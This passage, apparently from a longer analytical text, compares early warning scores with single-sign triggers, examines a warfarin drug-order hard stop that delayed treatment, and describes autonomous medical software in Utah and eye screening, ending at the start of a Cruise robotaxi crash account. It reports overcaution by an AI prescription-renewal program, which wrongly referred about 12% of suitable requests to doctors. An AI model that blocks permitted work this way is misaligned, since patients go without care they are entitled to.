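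MET criteria need no arithmetic, which is an advantage over scores that nurses add up by hand. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems in Managing Deteriorating Patients*, a 2019 systematic review, cites a study in which staff calculated NEWS wrongly for 18.9% of patients, with more errors at high scores. Avoiding arithmetic is no longer an advantage in hospitals where a handheld device calculates the score.

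### What the area under the curve leaves out

Researchers developed the predecessor of NEWS in Portsmouth, and prediction rules usually work best where they were built. Two comparisons come from American hospitals. Both measure accuracy by the area under the curve, the probability that a patient who deteriorates has a higher score than one who doesn't. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect scoring system would give 1.

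Green, Lander and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the Between the Flags calling criteria*, used records from five hospitals. Between the Flags, an Australian set of single triggers, had an area under the curve of 0.663. NEWS had 0.718, and eCART, a statistical model that a computer calculates from the electronic record, had 0.801. Two of the paper's authors, Matthew Churpek and Dana Edelson, helped develop eCART.

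Liu, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients With and Without Infection*, found a wider gap in 1.5 million hospital stays in California and Illinois. For predicting death, NEWS had an area under the curve of 0.87 and 0.86 in the two states. Between the Flags scored lowest of the five systems tested, at 0.73 and 0.74.

These figures probably exaggerate the advantage of scores over gates. A score with 21 possible values can rank patients finely, but a yes-or-no rule can only divide them into two groups, and its area is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. In Smith and colleagues' data, NEWS has an area of 0.88 on its full scale, but only 0.71 when it is used just to decide whether the total has reached 7. A ward that calls a team at 7 gets the performance of the yes-or-no rule. NEWS still did better in the comparison at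 equal false-alarm rates, which doesn't have this problem.

The full range of total scores is useful because a hospital can attach different responses to different totals and move the thresholds to suit its staffing, whereas a medical emergency team (MET) system either sends the whole team or sends no one.

More complicated models can predict better still, but they don't always. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared scores across 362,926 hospital encounters. The computer model eCART had an area under the curve of 0.895, compared with 0.831 for NEWS2, which a nurse can add up on paper. Another computer model, the Epic Deterioration Index, did slightly worse than NEWS2, at 0.808.

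### Patients who need treatment now

The best evidence for single triggers comes from an emergency department in Oslo. *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients* (Engebretsen, Bogstrand and colleagues, 2020) studied 1,586 patients in the two most urgent triage groups. Under its own criteria, the hospital called a team for any one extreme sign, such as a pulse above 130 or a breathing rate below 8 or above 40. NEWS2 already gives 3 points for 25 breaths a minute, so the Oslo limits are closer to the extreme triggers that Jarvis and colleagues had in mind.

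After adjustment for age, other illnesses and treatment, patients who met a single-sign criterion had 1.69 times the odds of dying, compared with 1.64 times for patients with a NEWS2 total above 6. No other rule had a statistically significant association with death.

The difference between 1.69 and 1.64 is far too small to favor either rule, since each has an uncertainty range of about 1 to 2.7. The ranking also depends on the adjustment. Without it, the odds ratio was 2.77 for NEWS2 and 1.82 for the single-sign criteria. One adjustment was for whether an emergency team had treated the patient or the patient had received intensive care, and the criteria are used to help decide who gets a team. Neither rule was good at separating patients who died from those who survived, but NEWS2 was better, with an area under the curve of 0.624 against 0.568. The comparison is fair because both were yes-or-no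 rules.

The clearer result is for treatment within the department, such as putting in a breathing tube or giving drugs to support blood pressure. Patients who met a single-sign criterion had 3.27 times the adjusted odds of needing such treatment, compared with at most 2.62 for any NEWS2 threshold. Engebretsen and colleagues suggest that many of these patients had one failing organ, which adds few points to the total but still needs immediate treatment. Patient A is in the same situation. The statistical model behind the 3.27 fitted the data poorly, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but the explanation makes sense. An extreme single sign can show that a patient already needs help, while a total works well for predicting who will deteriorate over the next day.

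Even so, Engebretsen and colleagues proposed considering a NEWS2 total above 4 as a trigger in addition to single signs. A total above 4 had the strongest association with admission to intensive care.

*A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration* (2025) makes a stronger claim for single signs, crediting them with a lower activation threshold and a broader clinical scope. The lower threshold is a weak argument for using single signs, because a hospital can also find more patients by lowering its NEWS threshold. The broader scope is a better argument, because a single-sign list can include problems that NEWS doesn't measure, such as seizures or a blocked airway. Smith and colleagues expect the practical effect to be small, since airway problems accounted for about 2% of emergency calls in one ten-year record and seizures for 0.6%.

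### Whether patients do better

All of these comparisons measure prediction. Researchers took signs that nurses had recorded, worked out which rule would have triggered, and checked what happened to the patient. Even the Belgian team, which recorded events as they occurred, calculated the scores afterward. None of the researchers assigned some wards to single triggers and others to total scores and then counted deaths.

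Treatment distorts this kind of evidence. If a nurse notices a patient's low blood pressure and a doctor corrects it in time, no event follows, and a correct alert is counted as a false alarm. The rule that best matches what staff already notice can therefore look worse than it is.

Prediction can also be accurate without being useful. In Birmingham, doctors had already decided against resuscitating 943 of the 1,076 patients who died outside intensive care. Most studies count correct predictions of such deaths in a score's favour. When Pankhurst and colleagues excluded these patients, a NEWS2 total of 5 on the first score of the day preceded only 46% of events. They conclude that the usual studies overstate how well the score finds patients whom a new call could help.

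Alerts also take up staff time. If each one took a clinician an hour, responding to every total of 5 in Birmingham would require 7.8 full-time clinicians per 100 beds, and adding the single-sign rule would raise that to 11. Limiting the response to one visit per patient per day reduces the figures to 2.6 and 4. In more than half of the events, the day's first score had not triggered an alert, so those patients depended on ward rounds and on nurses noticing that something was wrong. Clinicians responding to alerts would have less time for both.

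The evidence on outcomes is much weaker than the evidence on prediction. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* (Pospíšil, Friessová and colleagues, 2026) summarizes 21 systematic reviews covering 343 studies. It rates the scores' predictions as moderate to good but their effect on patients as uncertain. One meta-analysis found fewer unexpected deaths after hospitals introduced a score, but it relied mostly on nonrandomized studies. Randomized evidence shows no clear reduction in unplanned intensive care admissions and no consistent reduction in cardiac arrests. A 2021 Cochrane review also concluded that warning scores and emergency teams may make little or no difference to hospital deaths.

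The choice of rule still matters, but a rule can help only if staff respond to it. The 2019 review cites a hospital where the response to NEWS was inadequate in 25.9% of cases. Pankhurst and colleagues point to a more encouraging example, a program at Kaiser Permanente hospitals in California. Its computer model used laboratory results and other illnesses as well as vital signs, and produced only 2.8 alerts per 100 patients a day, compared with 37.6 for a NEWS2 total of 5 in Birmingham. Specially trained nurses reviewed each alert remotely before involving the ward. Deaths within 30 days fell among the patients the model flagged, but the hospitals had introduced the model, the low alert rate and the nurses together, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the rule.

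## A drug-order block that delayed treatment

Doctors in many hospitals enter drug orders on a computer, which can warn about an order or refuse to process it. A refusal is a gate on the doctor's action. Researchers judged vital-sign triggers mostly from past records, but *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar and Aberra, 2010) tested an order gate in a randomized trial at two Philadelphia hospitals. The gate blocked orders for two drugs together, and it stopped many more orders than the hospitals' usual safeguard did. An ethics board ended the trial early because four patients had gone without drugs they needed.

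### Two drugs that interact

Warfarin slows blood clotting. Too little allows dangerous clots, and too much causes bleeding. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic, slows the liver's breakdown of warfarin, so a previously safe dose can cause serious bleeding. Brian Strom, who led the trial, called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter," according to Penn Medicine, the university health system that runs both hospitals.

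Some patients need both drugs anyway, because the antibiotic is the best treatment for certain serious infections. It also prevents Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weakened immune systems, including some with HIV.

### What the clinician saw

The trial began in August 2006 and randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians, to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the prescriber to warn about the bleeding risk, which was already the hospitals' practice. In the other group, clinicians saw a window stating that the computer couldn't process the order. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) reproduces the message, in which the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic.

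The block worked like this:

```
Would the patient be on both drugs?
|-- no  --> process the order
|-- yes --> Is the antibiotic for preventing Pneumocystis pneumonia?
            |-- yes --> process the order
            |-- no  --> block the order until the clinician
                        calls the pharmacy or, for a warfarin
                        order, stops the antibiotic
```

Clinicians used the Pneumocystis exception, which they could enter on the computer, for only seven alerts. For every other patient who needed both drugs, they had to make a phone call. Strom's group called the block a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could get past it, but only by a method the designers had deliberately made inconvenient.

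### Fewer repeat orders

The trial counted a success whenever the clinician didn't order the same drug again within ten minutes. For the control group, the computer recorded when an alert would have appeared.

| | Computer block | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts, shown or only recorded | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
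| Drug reordered within ten minutes | 83 (42.8%) | 128 (86.5%) |

Strom and Schinnar describe clinicians who faced the block as 88% less likely to reorder. That figure is the reduction in the odds, adjusted for the type of clinician and for repeated alerts to the same person. The share of alerts that ended in a reorder fell by about half, which is still a large effect.

The success rate was highest in the first three months and then fell steadily, but the groups still differed when the trial ended. Warfarin accounted for 78 of the 83 reorders in the group with the block, according to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*.

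### Four delays

One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient didn't get it as a preventive treatment. Two others waited for warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. The block already had an exception for preventing Pneumocystis, which would have applied to the critically ill patient if that was why they needed the antibiotic, but the message mentioned only the pharmacy.

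Strom told Reuters Health that clinicians had probably become distracted partway through an order and never called the pharmacist, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Because the block stopped an order until the clinician acted to restart it, a forgotten call left the patient without one of the drugs. In the control group, where the pharmacist had to act to stop the order, a forgotten call left the patient on both.

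A blocked order therefore needed a fallback that didn't rely on the clinician's memory. The computer could have sent each blocked order to a pharmacist, who would phone the prescriber within a set time. This would have kept the block while using a safeguard the hospitals already had.

The four patients' medical records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine reported that none of the four was harmed. Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying the block "actually hurt people." The records don't support that claim, unless missing a needed drug counts as harm in itself.

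### What four cases can show

Delays in four of 52 patients give a rate of about 8%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 19%. If the control group had no such delays, chance alone would put all four in the group with the block about 8% of the time, so the count is weak evidence that the block caused them. The individual cases are stronger evidence because the investigators looked for delays that were likely or definitely related to the block.

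The absence of injury is even weaker evidence that such delays are safe. If half of all delays like these caused harm, a set of four would still cause none about 6% of the time.

The trial also didn't establish how many patients the block protected from bleeding. Strom and Schinnar write that it isn't clear whether the benefits outweighed the harms, and that finding out would require the records of the patients who received both drugs. The board had to act without that comparison. Stopping was reasonable because the hospitals could go back to the pharmacist's call, and the trial had only about a month left. The hospitals then dropped the block altogether.

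### Orders stopped and patients treated well

The trial's measure could improve while patients' treatment got worse, because it ignored whether a patient needed both drugs:

| Clinician's response | Patient needs both drugs | Patient can do without one |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't reorder within ten minutes | Counts as a success, but is a wrong block | Counts as a success |
| Reorders within ten minutes | Counts as a failure, but the treatment is right | Counts as a failure, and is a wrong pass |

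A computer that permanently blocked every joint order would have had a perfect score. The same measure counted a case as a success if the clinician forgot to call the pharmacy, even if the patient then waited three days for the drug.

The ten-minute window causes other problems. A pharmacist may not phone that quickly, so a control-group clinician who canceled an order after a later call could still count as a failure. The alert told anyone ordering warfarin to stop the antibiotic first. A clinician who followed that instruction and ordered warfarin again within ten minutes would also seem to count as a failure.

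Penn Medicine reported in 2010 that some 300 patients a year were receiving both drugs, in some cases for good reason. The measure would have been adequate if almost nobody needed both, but with that many patients, a trial also has to measure how long those who need both wait for them.

### A required response instead of a block

The terms for these alerts vary, but TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* gives definitions from a 2018 review by Yale researchers. A hard stop either prevents the user from continuing or requires a third party's permission. A soft stop lets the user continue after entering a reason. A passive alert displays information without interrupting the user.

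Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) also tested an alert that only required a response, in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*. The alert concerned joint orders of warfarin and NSAIDs, painkillers such as ibuprofen that, like warfarin, raise the risk of bleeding. They randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to either an alert they had to answer or the software's standard passive alert.

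Clinicians didn't reorder the drug after 25% of the alerts that required an answer and 28% of the passive ones. The adjusted odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high when an answer was required, with an uncertainty range of 0.69 to 2.16. The trial found no benefit from requiring an answer, though a modest benefit remains possible.

The two trials involved different drugs and different control groups, so they don't directly compare a block with a soft stop. Still, the results suggest that making clinicians phone someone changes what they order, but a warning they only have to acknowledge adds little. The phone call also created a new way for treatment to go wrong, because an order could be left unfinished. That is much less likely with an alert that a clinician can answer in seconds.

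### Overrides and alert fatigue

Clinicians override most drug interaction alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, combines earlier studies and estimates an override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, which *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes as overriding that becomes a habit after too many false alarms. The counterpart with AI agents is approval fatigue.

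But a high override rate doesn't prove fatigue. Suppose 10 of every 100 alerts matter. A careful doctor who follows only those 10 has an override rate of 90%. A tired doctor who overrides 80% at random has a lower rate, but follows only about two of the 10 that matter. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that reviewers judged anywhere from 3.2% to over 90% of overrides inappropriate, so the overall rate is a poor measure of safety.

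Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that stated how to measure alert fatigue. That review used the number of alerts. They propose looking for a significant, lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. The falling success rate in the warfarin trial looks like fatigue, but the trial didn't separate appropriate responses from inappropriate ones. Clinicians may have stopped paying attention or learned how to get needed drugs past the block.

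Fatigue is one reason to make an alert harder to dismiss, but users may find other ways around a hard stop. The Yale review covered 32 studies, and three of the ten that examined users' experience found poor acceptance. In one, clinicians avoided a chemotherapy note template because it contained hard stops. In another, the researchers suspected that users were entering false data to stay below the value that triggered a stop. False entries would make a gate appear to work when people had only changed its input.

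### What the reviews measured

Most studies in the Yale review reported improvements, and hard stops did better than soft ones in three of the four studies that compared them. But none of the studies compared adverse event rates under the two kinds of stop. The evidence is therefore strongest on whether a block changes what clinicians do. That isn't enough to judge a block, because it can change what clinicians order and still delay treatment, as it did in the warfarin trial.

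Two reviews from 2025 cover prescribing alerts more broadly, and both show the same gap. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) found that 58 of 69 studies reported better prescribing. Only 11 reported patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit. The better-controlled studies were also less favorable, with prescribing improving in 8 of the 13 randomized trials compared with 50 of the 56 other studies. Bell and colleagues count the warfarin trial among the eight, but note separately that it ended early because of the delays.

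*Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) used stricter criteria and found only eight eligible studies, seven of them randomized, with 43,413 patients. Alerts roughly doubled the odds of the intended change in prescribing, but they didn't significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted (odds ratio 0.86, uncertainty range 0.56 to 1.34). That range includes both a worthwhile benefit and some harm, so the finding is better read as a lack of good evidence than as proof that alerts don't work.

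A hospital study published in August 2026, *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, compared three levels of alert:

| Level | Alerts | Orders stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.91% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 0.99% |

The hospital used the mandatory level for fewer than 3% of its alerts. The study recommends mandatory alerts for contraindications, where a patient's condition or other drugs make a medicine unsafe, and reminders for low-risk problems. Like the ten-minute measure, its percentages count stopped orders without showing how many patients needed the drugs. The alert levels were also used for different kinds of problem, so the level may not explain the whole difference.

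### Making the right exceptions easy

In an editorial published with the warfarin trial, David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston argued that the patients who needed the antibiotic faced a greater risk from the delay than from the interaction. A gate that responds only to the pair of drugs blocks the order whether the patient has a dangerous infection or could easily take another antibiotic.

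Strom suggested making the process less complicated to reduce the delays. This is hard to do without weakening the block, because the inconvenience was probably much of the reason it worked. If clinicians could have dismissed it with a click, it might have achieved no more than the NSAID alert.

An exception for a known medical need avoids some of this conflict because it depends on the patient's condition rather than on how much effort the clinician is willing to make. The Pneumocystis exception worked this way but covered only one reason for using the antibiotic. A longer list could have included other infections that the antibiotic treats best, with a pharmacist on call for cases not listed. A busy clinician might select a false reason to get past the block, so someone would need to check the stated reasons against patients' records.

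Strom also advised using hard stops very sparingly, where there is no alternative. His example was prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman. Hard stops also work well for extreme doses. In *Small Effort, Big Payoff… Automated Maximum Dose Alerts with Hard Stops*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) recommends blocking doses of conventional amphotericin B, an antifungal drug, above 1.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. If a hospital doesn't reliably record patients' weights, ISMP suggests a "catastrophic dose limit" that catches only massive overdoses. Such a high limit lets many smaller errors through, but it will rarely delay a dose that a patient needs.

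Even a well-chosen gate can behave unexpectedly once people use it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert for suicidal patients that responded to diagnoses such as depression anywhere on a patient's problem list, instead of the admission diagnosis. Strom and Schinnar argue that hospitals should evaluate such software for unintended effects, as regulators require for new drugs. In their own trial, the ethics board was at first so sure the block would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical. It approved the trial on condition that the investigators check for harm every month, and those checks found the four delays.

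## Medical software that acts without a clinician

The Philadelphia trial tested a gate on doctors' orders, but some medical software now makes decisions itself. In Utah, Doctronic is testing a program intended to renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. Since 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed another program, IDx-DR, to screen for diabetic eye disease without a specialist. In both systems, gates determine which patients the software may handle, and a trained model makes the decision for each of them.

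### What the Utah program may renew

State and federal laws don't normally allow software to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its requirements for a pilot that began in January 2026, and the FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the software to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new drug or change the treatment. Despite its title, the agreement was signed by the parties in October 2025. The software may renew only the 192 drugs on an attached list, which covers common treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, along with birth control and vitamins.

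The agreement excludes controlled substances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also names injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring as exclusions. The last exclusion is looser than it sounds, because the list included four drugs for which the office proposed requiring blood test results in the same memorandum: apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting, and chlorthalidone, a diuretic. The list did not include warfarin.

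### The gates in order

Written as a decision tree, the main checks are:

```
Can the software confirm the patient's identity and read
a matching name, drug and dose on the photographed label?
|-- no  --> turn the patient away with a support address
|-- yes --> Is the drug on the list?
            |-- no  --> doctor
            |-- yes --> Do pharmacy records show a newer,
                        different prescription?
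                        |-- yes --> doctor
                        |-- no  --> Do the patient's answers
                                    raise a concern?
                                    |-- yes --> doctor
                                    |-- no  --> Does the model find

renewal appropriate?

|-- no  --> doctor

|-- yes --> renew
```

The agreement also limits how often a patient can renew a drug without seeing a clinician, and the patient or the pharmacist can ask for a doctor's review.

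The interview covers whether the drug still works, as well as side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests that are due. The software must refer the case to a doctor if information conflicts, if the patient may have a complication from the drug, or if the case's complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds." The agreement specifies neither the thresholds nor the exact answers that trigger a referral, so an outsider can't tell which decisions follow gating rules and which depend on the model's judgment.

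The office was more specific about blood thinners in May 2026, when it proposed that the software ask about unusual bruising and other signs of bleeding, possible symptoms of bleeding in the brain, newly started painkillers such as ibuprofen, and recent or planned invasive procedures. A "yes" to any of these would send the case to a doctor. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, mentions only "clarification of process on certain drugs," which doesn't confirm that these questions are in use.

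Suppose a woman wants to renew amlodipine, a blood pressure drug. Her identity, label and pharmacy records match, the drug is on the list, and she reports no side effects or changes in her health. She passes every gate, and the model recommends a renewal.

A man who has taken the same dose of apixaban for two years also passes the first three gates. But he has just started taking ibuprofen for a sore knee, so under the proposed questions the software refers him to a doctor, however good his other answers are. This gate depends on him telling the software about the ibuprofen, because his pharmacy records probably won't show it if he bought it without a prescription.

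### How many renewals doctors check

Under the agreement, doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal afterward. They then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The company has described the first phase differently. Fortune (2026) reports that doctors would review the first 250 renewals per medication category, and Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) gives the same number per drug class. The list has nine classes, so the total would be 2,250 renewals. The signed agreement doesn't include this larger number, but it may be a later change, since the state can amend the plan in writing.

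The difference matters most for the riskier drugs. If 4% of patients take an anti-clotting drug, the first 250 patients will include only about ten who do. Even if the software handled all ten correctly, its true error rate for those drugs could plausibly be as high as 26%.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase seven months after launch. A doctor was approving every renewal, so the software was not yet acting autonomously. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* nevertheless advertises the company's AI as the only one in the United States with authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop."

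### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results as percentages. For every 100 requests, they work out as follows:

| Software's decision | Reviewing doctor agreed | Reviewing doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 66 | 6 |
| Send to a doctor | 19 | 9 |

The six disagreements in the first row are possible wrong passes, though the doctors wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and didn't necessarily think the renewal was wrong. The nine in the second row are wrong blocks, about 12% of the requests that the reviewing doctors considered suitable for renewal.

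The doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. A second doctor then reviewed the disputed ones, and in 97% of all cases at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because the second doctor saw only the disputed cases, so the extra review could only raise the rate of agreement. A fairer check would also give the second doctor a sample of the renewals the first had approved.

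The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case from the information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a symptom, the reviewer might not know about it either. The state has started an independent evaluation. According to its slides, reviewers agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. This comparison is useful, but two doctors can both miss something if neither was told about it.

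About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the risk in the disputed cases as "minor-to-moderate" at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Since a doctor had approved every renewal, this record shows how safe the software is when a doctor reviews its decisions.

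Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. That would reduce the number of requests blocked wrongly, but it could also let through some of the 19 cases that doctors agreed they needed to see. The 91% figure would no longer apply, because it describes the system before the change. The state's office welcomes the overcaution for now and says it isn't rushing to reduce it.

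Doctronic also claims that its system matches doctors' decisions 99.2% of the time. According to the agreement, this number comes from a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which the software's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its main diagnosis in 81%. The company's founders co-wrote the study. Urgent care is a different task from renewing a long-term prescription, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the system performs in the pilot.

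### A gate on medical records

The software has access to records of which drugs a pharmacy has dispensed, but not necessarily to the patient's medical record. It may therefore miss a new diagnosis, declining kidney function or a doctor's decision to stop a drug.

In its memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered a gate that would allow a renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's record or the patient agreed to a free video appointment. It recommended a weaker rule, under which Doctronic must encourage patients to do one of these things and record the reasons of any who decline. Because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, the office feared that a strict gate would shut out the people the pilot could help most. It also noted that pharmacists and telehealth doctors often renew prescriptions without a full record, and argued that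 the drug list already excludes the medicines for which the record matters most.

Those are good reasons to avoid too many wrong blocks, but the memorandum also contains the best argument on the other side, which is that missing information matters most in long-term illness and a text conversation lacks the physical examination available in an emergency department. A compromise would be to require the record only for drugs such as apixaban, which can be dangerous to renew if the patient's health has changed.

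Doctors' groups object to the pilot more broadly. Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical board signed a letter asking for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Regulators refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic*, 2026).

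That answers the concern about the first phase but not about later phases. The American College of Physicians wrote to the board in June that agreement rates alone don't show that the software is safe to use independently. The state has since set up a working group with the board and shortened the drug list. The state's slides list one drug as removed, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports two, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports several, including one for irregular heartbeats.

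A newer Utah pilot uses much narrower gates. Nolla Health's software scores a patient's acne from a face scan and prescribes a treatment from a list of only eight creams and gels. HealthDay reports that the company met with the medical board before the launch, and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Unlike Doctronic's software, Nolla's may start new treatments, but the short list limits the harm from a wrong score because the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

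### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina before the patient notices any change in vision. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, checks for this damage in photographs taken by clinic staff. In April 2018, the FDA authorized it as the first device to give a screening decision that no clinician had to interpret.

The patient must be at least 22 years old and have diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease. The FDA's terms exclude people who have persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, or who have had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye. These patients need an eye doctor whatever the photographs show. The terms also exclude pregnant patients, because the disease can worsen quickly during pregnancy, so advice to return in a year could be dangerous.

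Staff then take two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks whether they show the right area and are good enough in focus, color and exposure. If the photographs fail, staff retake them, using drops to widen the pupils if necessary. A patient whose photographs still fail gets no result and should see an eye doctor.

The diagnostic model runs only after that. Separate detectors look for signs such as bleeding and tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and a trained algorithm combines their outputs into a single result. Compensation makes sense here because all the signs are evidence about the same disease. The patient gets either a referral to an eye doctor or advice to repeat the test in 12 months.

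Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, and his colleagues published the software's main trial in 2018. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the software's results with expert readings of more detailed images. The software detected 173 of the 198 people who had more than mild disease (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't (89.5%). These figures leave out 48 people who had no complete expert reading and another 33, about 4% of those with one, for whom the software gave no result.

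### Accuracy and the patients without a result

Programs can fail to give a result much more often outside a trial. Google tested a similar program in clinics in Thailand, and Emma Beede and colleagues reported in 2020 that it had rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images, partly because of poor lighting. Some patients whose images were rejected had to travel to a specialist even though their eyes might have been healthy.

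Suppose two programs each screen 1,000 people, 200 of whom have the disease. Both detect 87% of the cases they assess, but one rejects 4% of people without assessing them and the other rejects 21%. Each program's rejection rate is the same for people with and without the disease.

| Patients rejected | Cases detected | Cases missed | Cases without a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 167 | 25 | 8 |
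| 21% | 137 | 21 | 42 |

The programs have the same published accuracy, and the second misses fewer cases. But it leaves 42 people with the disease dependent on the fallback, compared with 8 for the first. If 64% of them see an eye doctor, the first program leaves 28 cases undiagnosed in total and the second leaves 36. A company could also improve its accuracy figure by rejecting more of the difficult photographs. Utah's 91% agreement figure likewise covers only the 72% of requests that the software approved, and none of the drugs that the list excludes.

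The 64% comes from a randomized trial of autonomous eye screening in young people with diabetes, which Risa Wolf and colleagues published in 2024. It was the share of people with an abnormal result who then saw an eye doctor, so the rate for people with no result could be different. In Thailand, Google's team improved the fallback by having specialists review the rejected images, so those patients no longer automatically had to travel.

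Wolf's trial also tested the software on people below its minimum age, with participants aged 8 to 21. All of those offered the automated test completed an eye exam within six months, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye doctor as usual. The 2018 trial had included nobody under 22, so the minimum age reflected a lack of evidence about younger patients.

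## Robotaxi fallback rules in San Francisco, 2023 and 2025

Robotaxis need rules for what to do after a gate ends or interrupts a trip. A patient whose eye photographs fail the quality check can wait for a specialist, but a driverless taxi that stops in traffic immediately obstructs other people. In San Francisco, two companies' rules failed in opposite ways. In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged an injured woman about 20 feet when it should have stayed still. In December 2025, some cars run by Waymo, which belongs to Alphabet, remained stopped at unlit traffic signals when they should have driven on.

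### What counts as a safe stop

When a self-driving car can't finish a trip, it should reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition." Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that this name overstates the requirement. The industry standard, SAE J3016, defines it as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, but not necessarily to the lowest possible level. A car stopped in a traffic lane can meet the definition and still block an ambulance.

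Cruise had several ways of reaching this state. For faults in the car itself, the choice depended on how well the car could still drive, as Cruise (2024) set out in a filing to California regulators:

| Degraded state | Condition of the car | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor fault, full driving ability | Finish the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under stricter limits, then return for repair |
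| 3 | Reduced performance | Pull over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving functions | Slow gradually while steering away from places such as intersections |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving functions | Stop quickly in the lane |

The less able the car is to drive, the less it moves before stopping. This makes sense when the danger comes from the car's own faults, but after a collision, a fully working car may have a person underneath it. Cruise had a separate rule for collisions.

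### Nine seconds on 5th Street

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing ahead of them against the pedestrian signal. She cleared the Cruise car's lane but stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her, throwing her in front of the Cruise car, and fled.

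Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to investigate. Its report gives this sequence:

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | Cruise car starts to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
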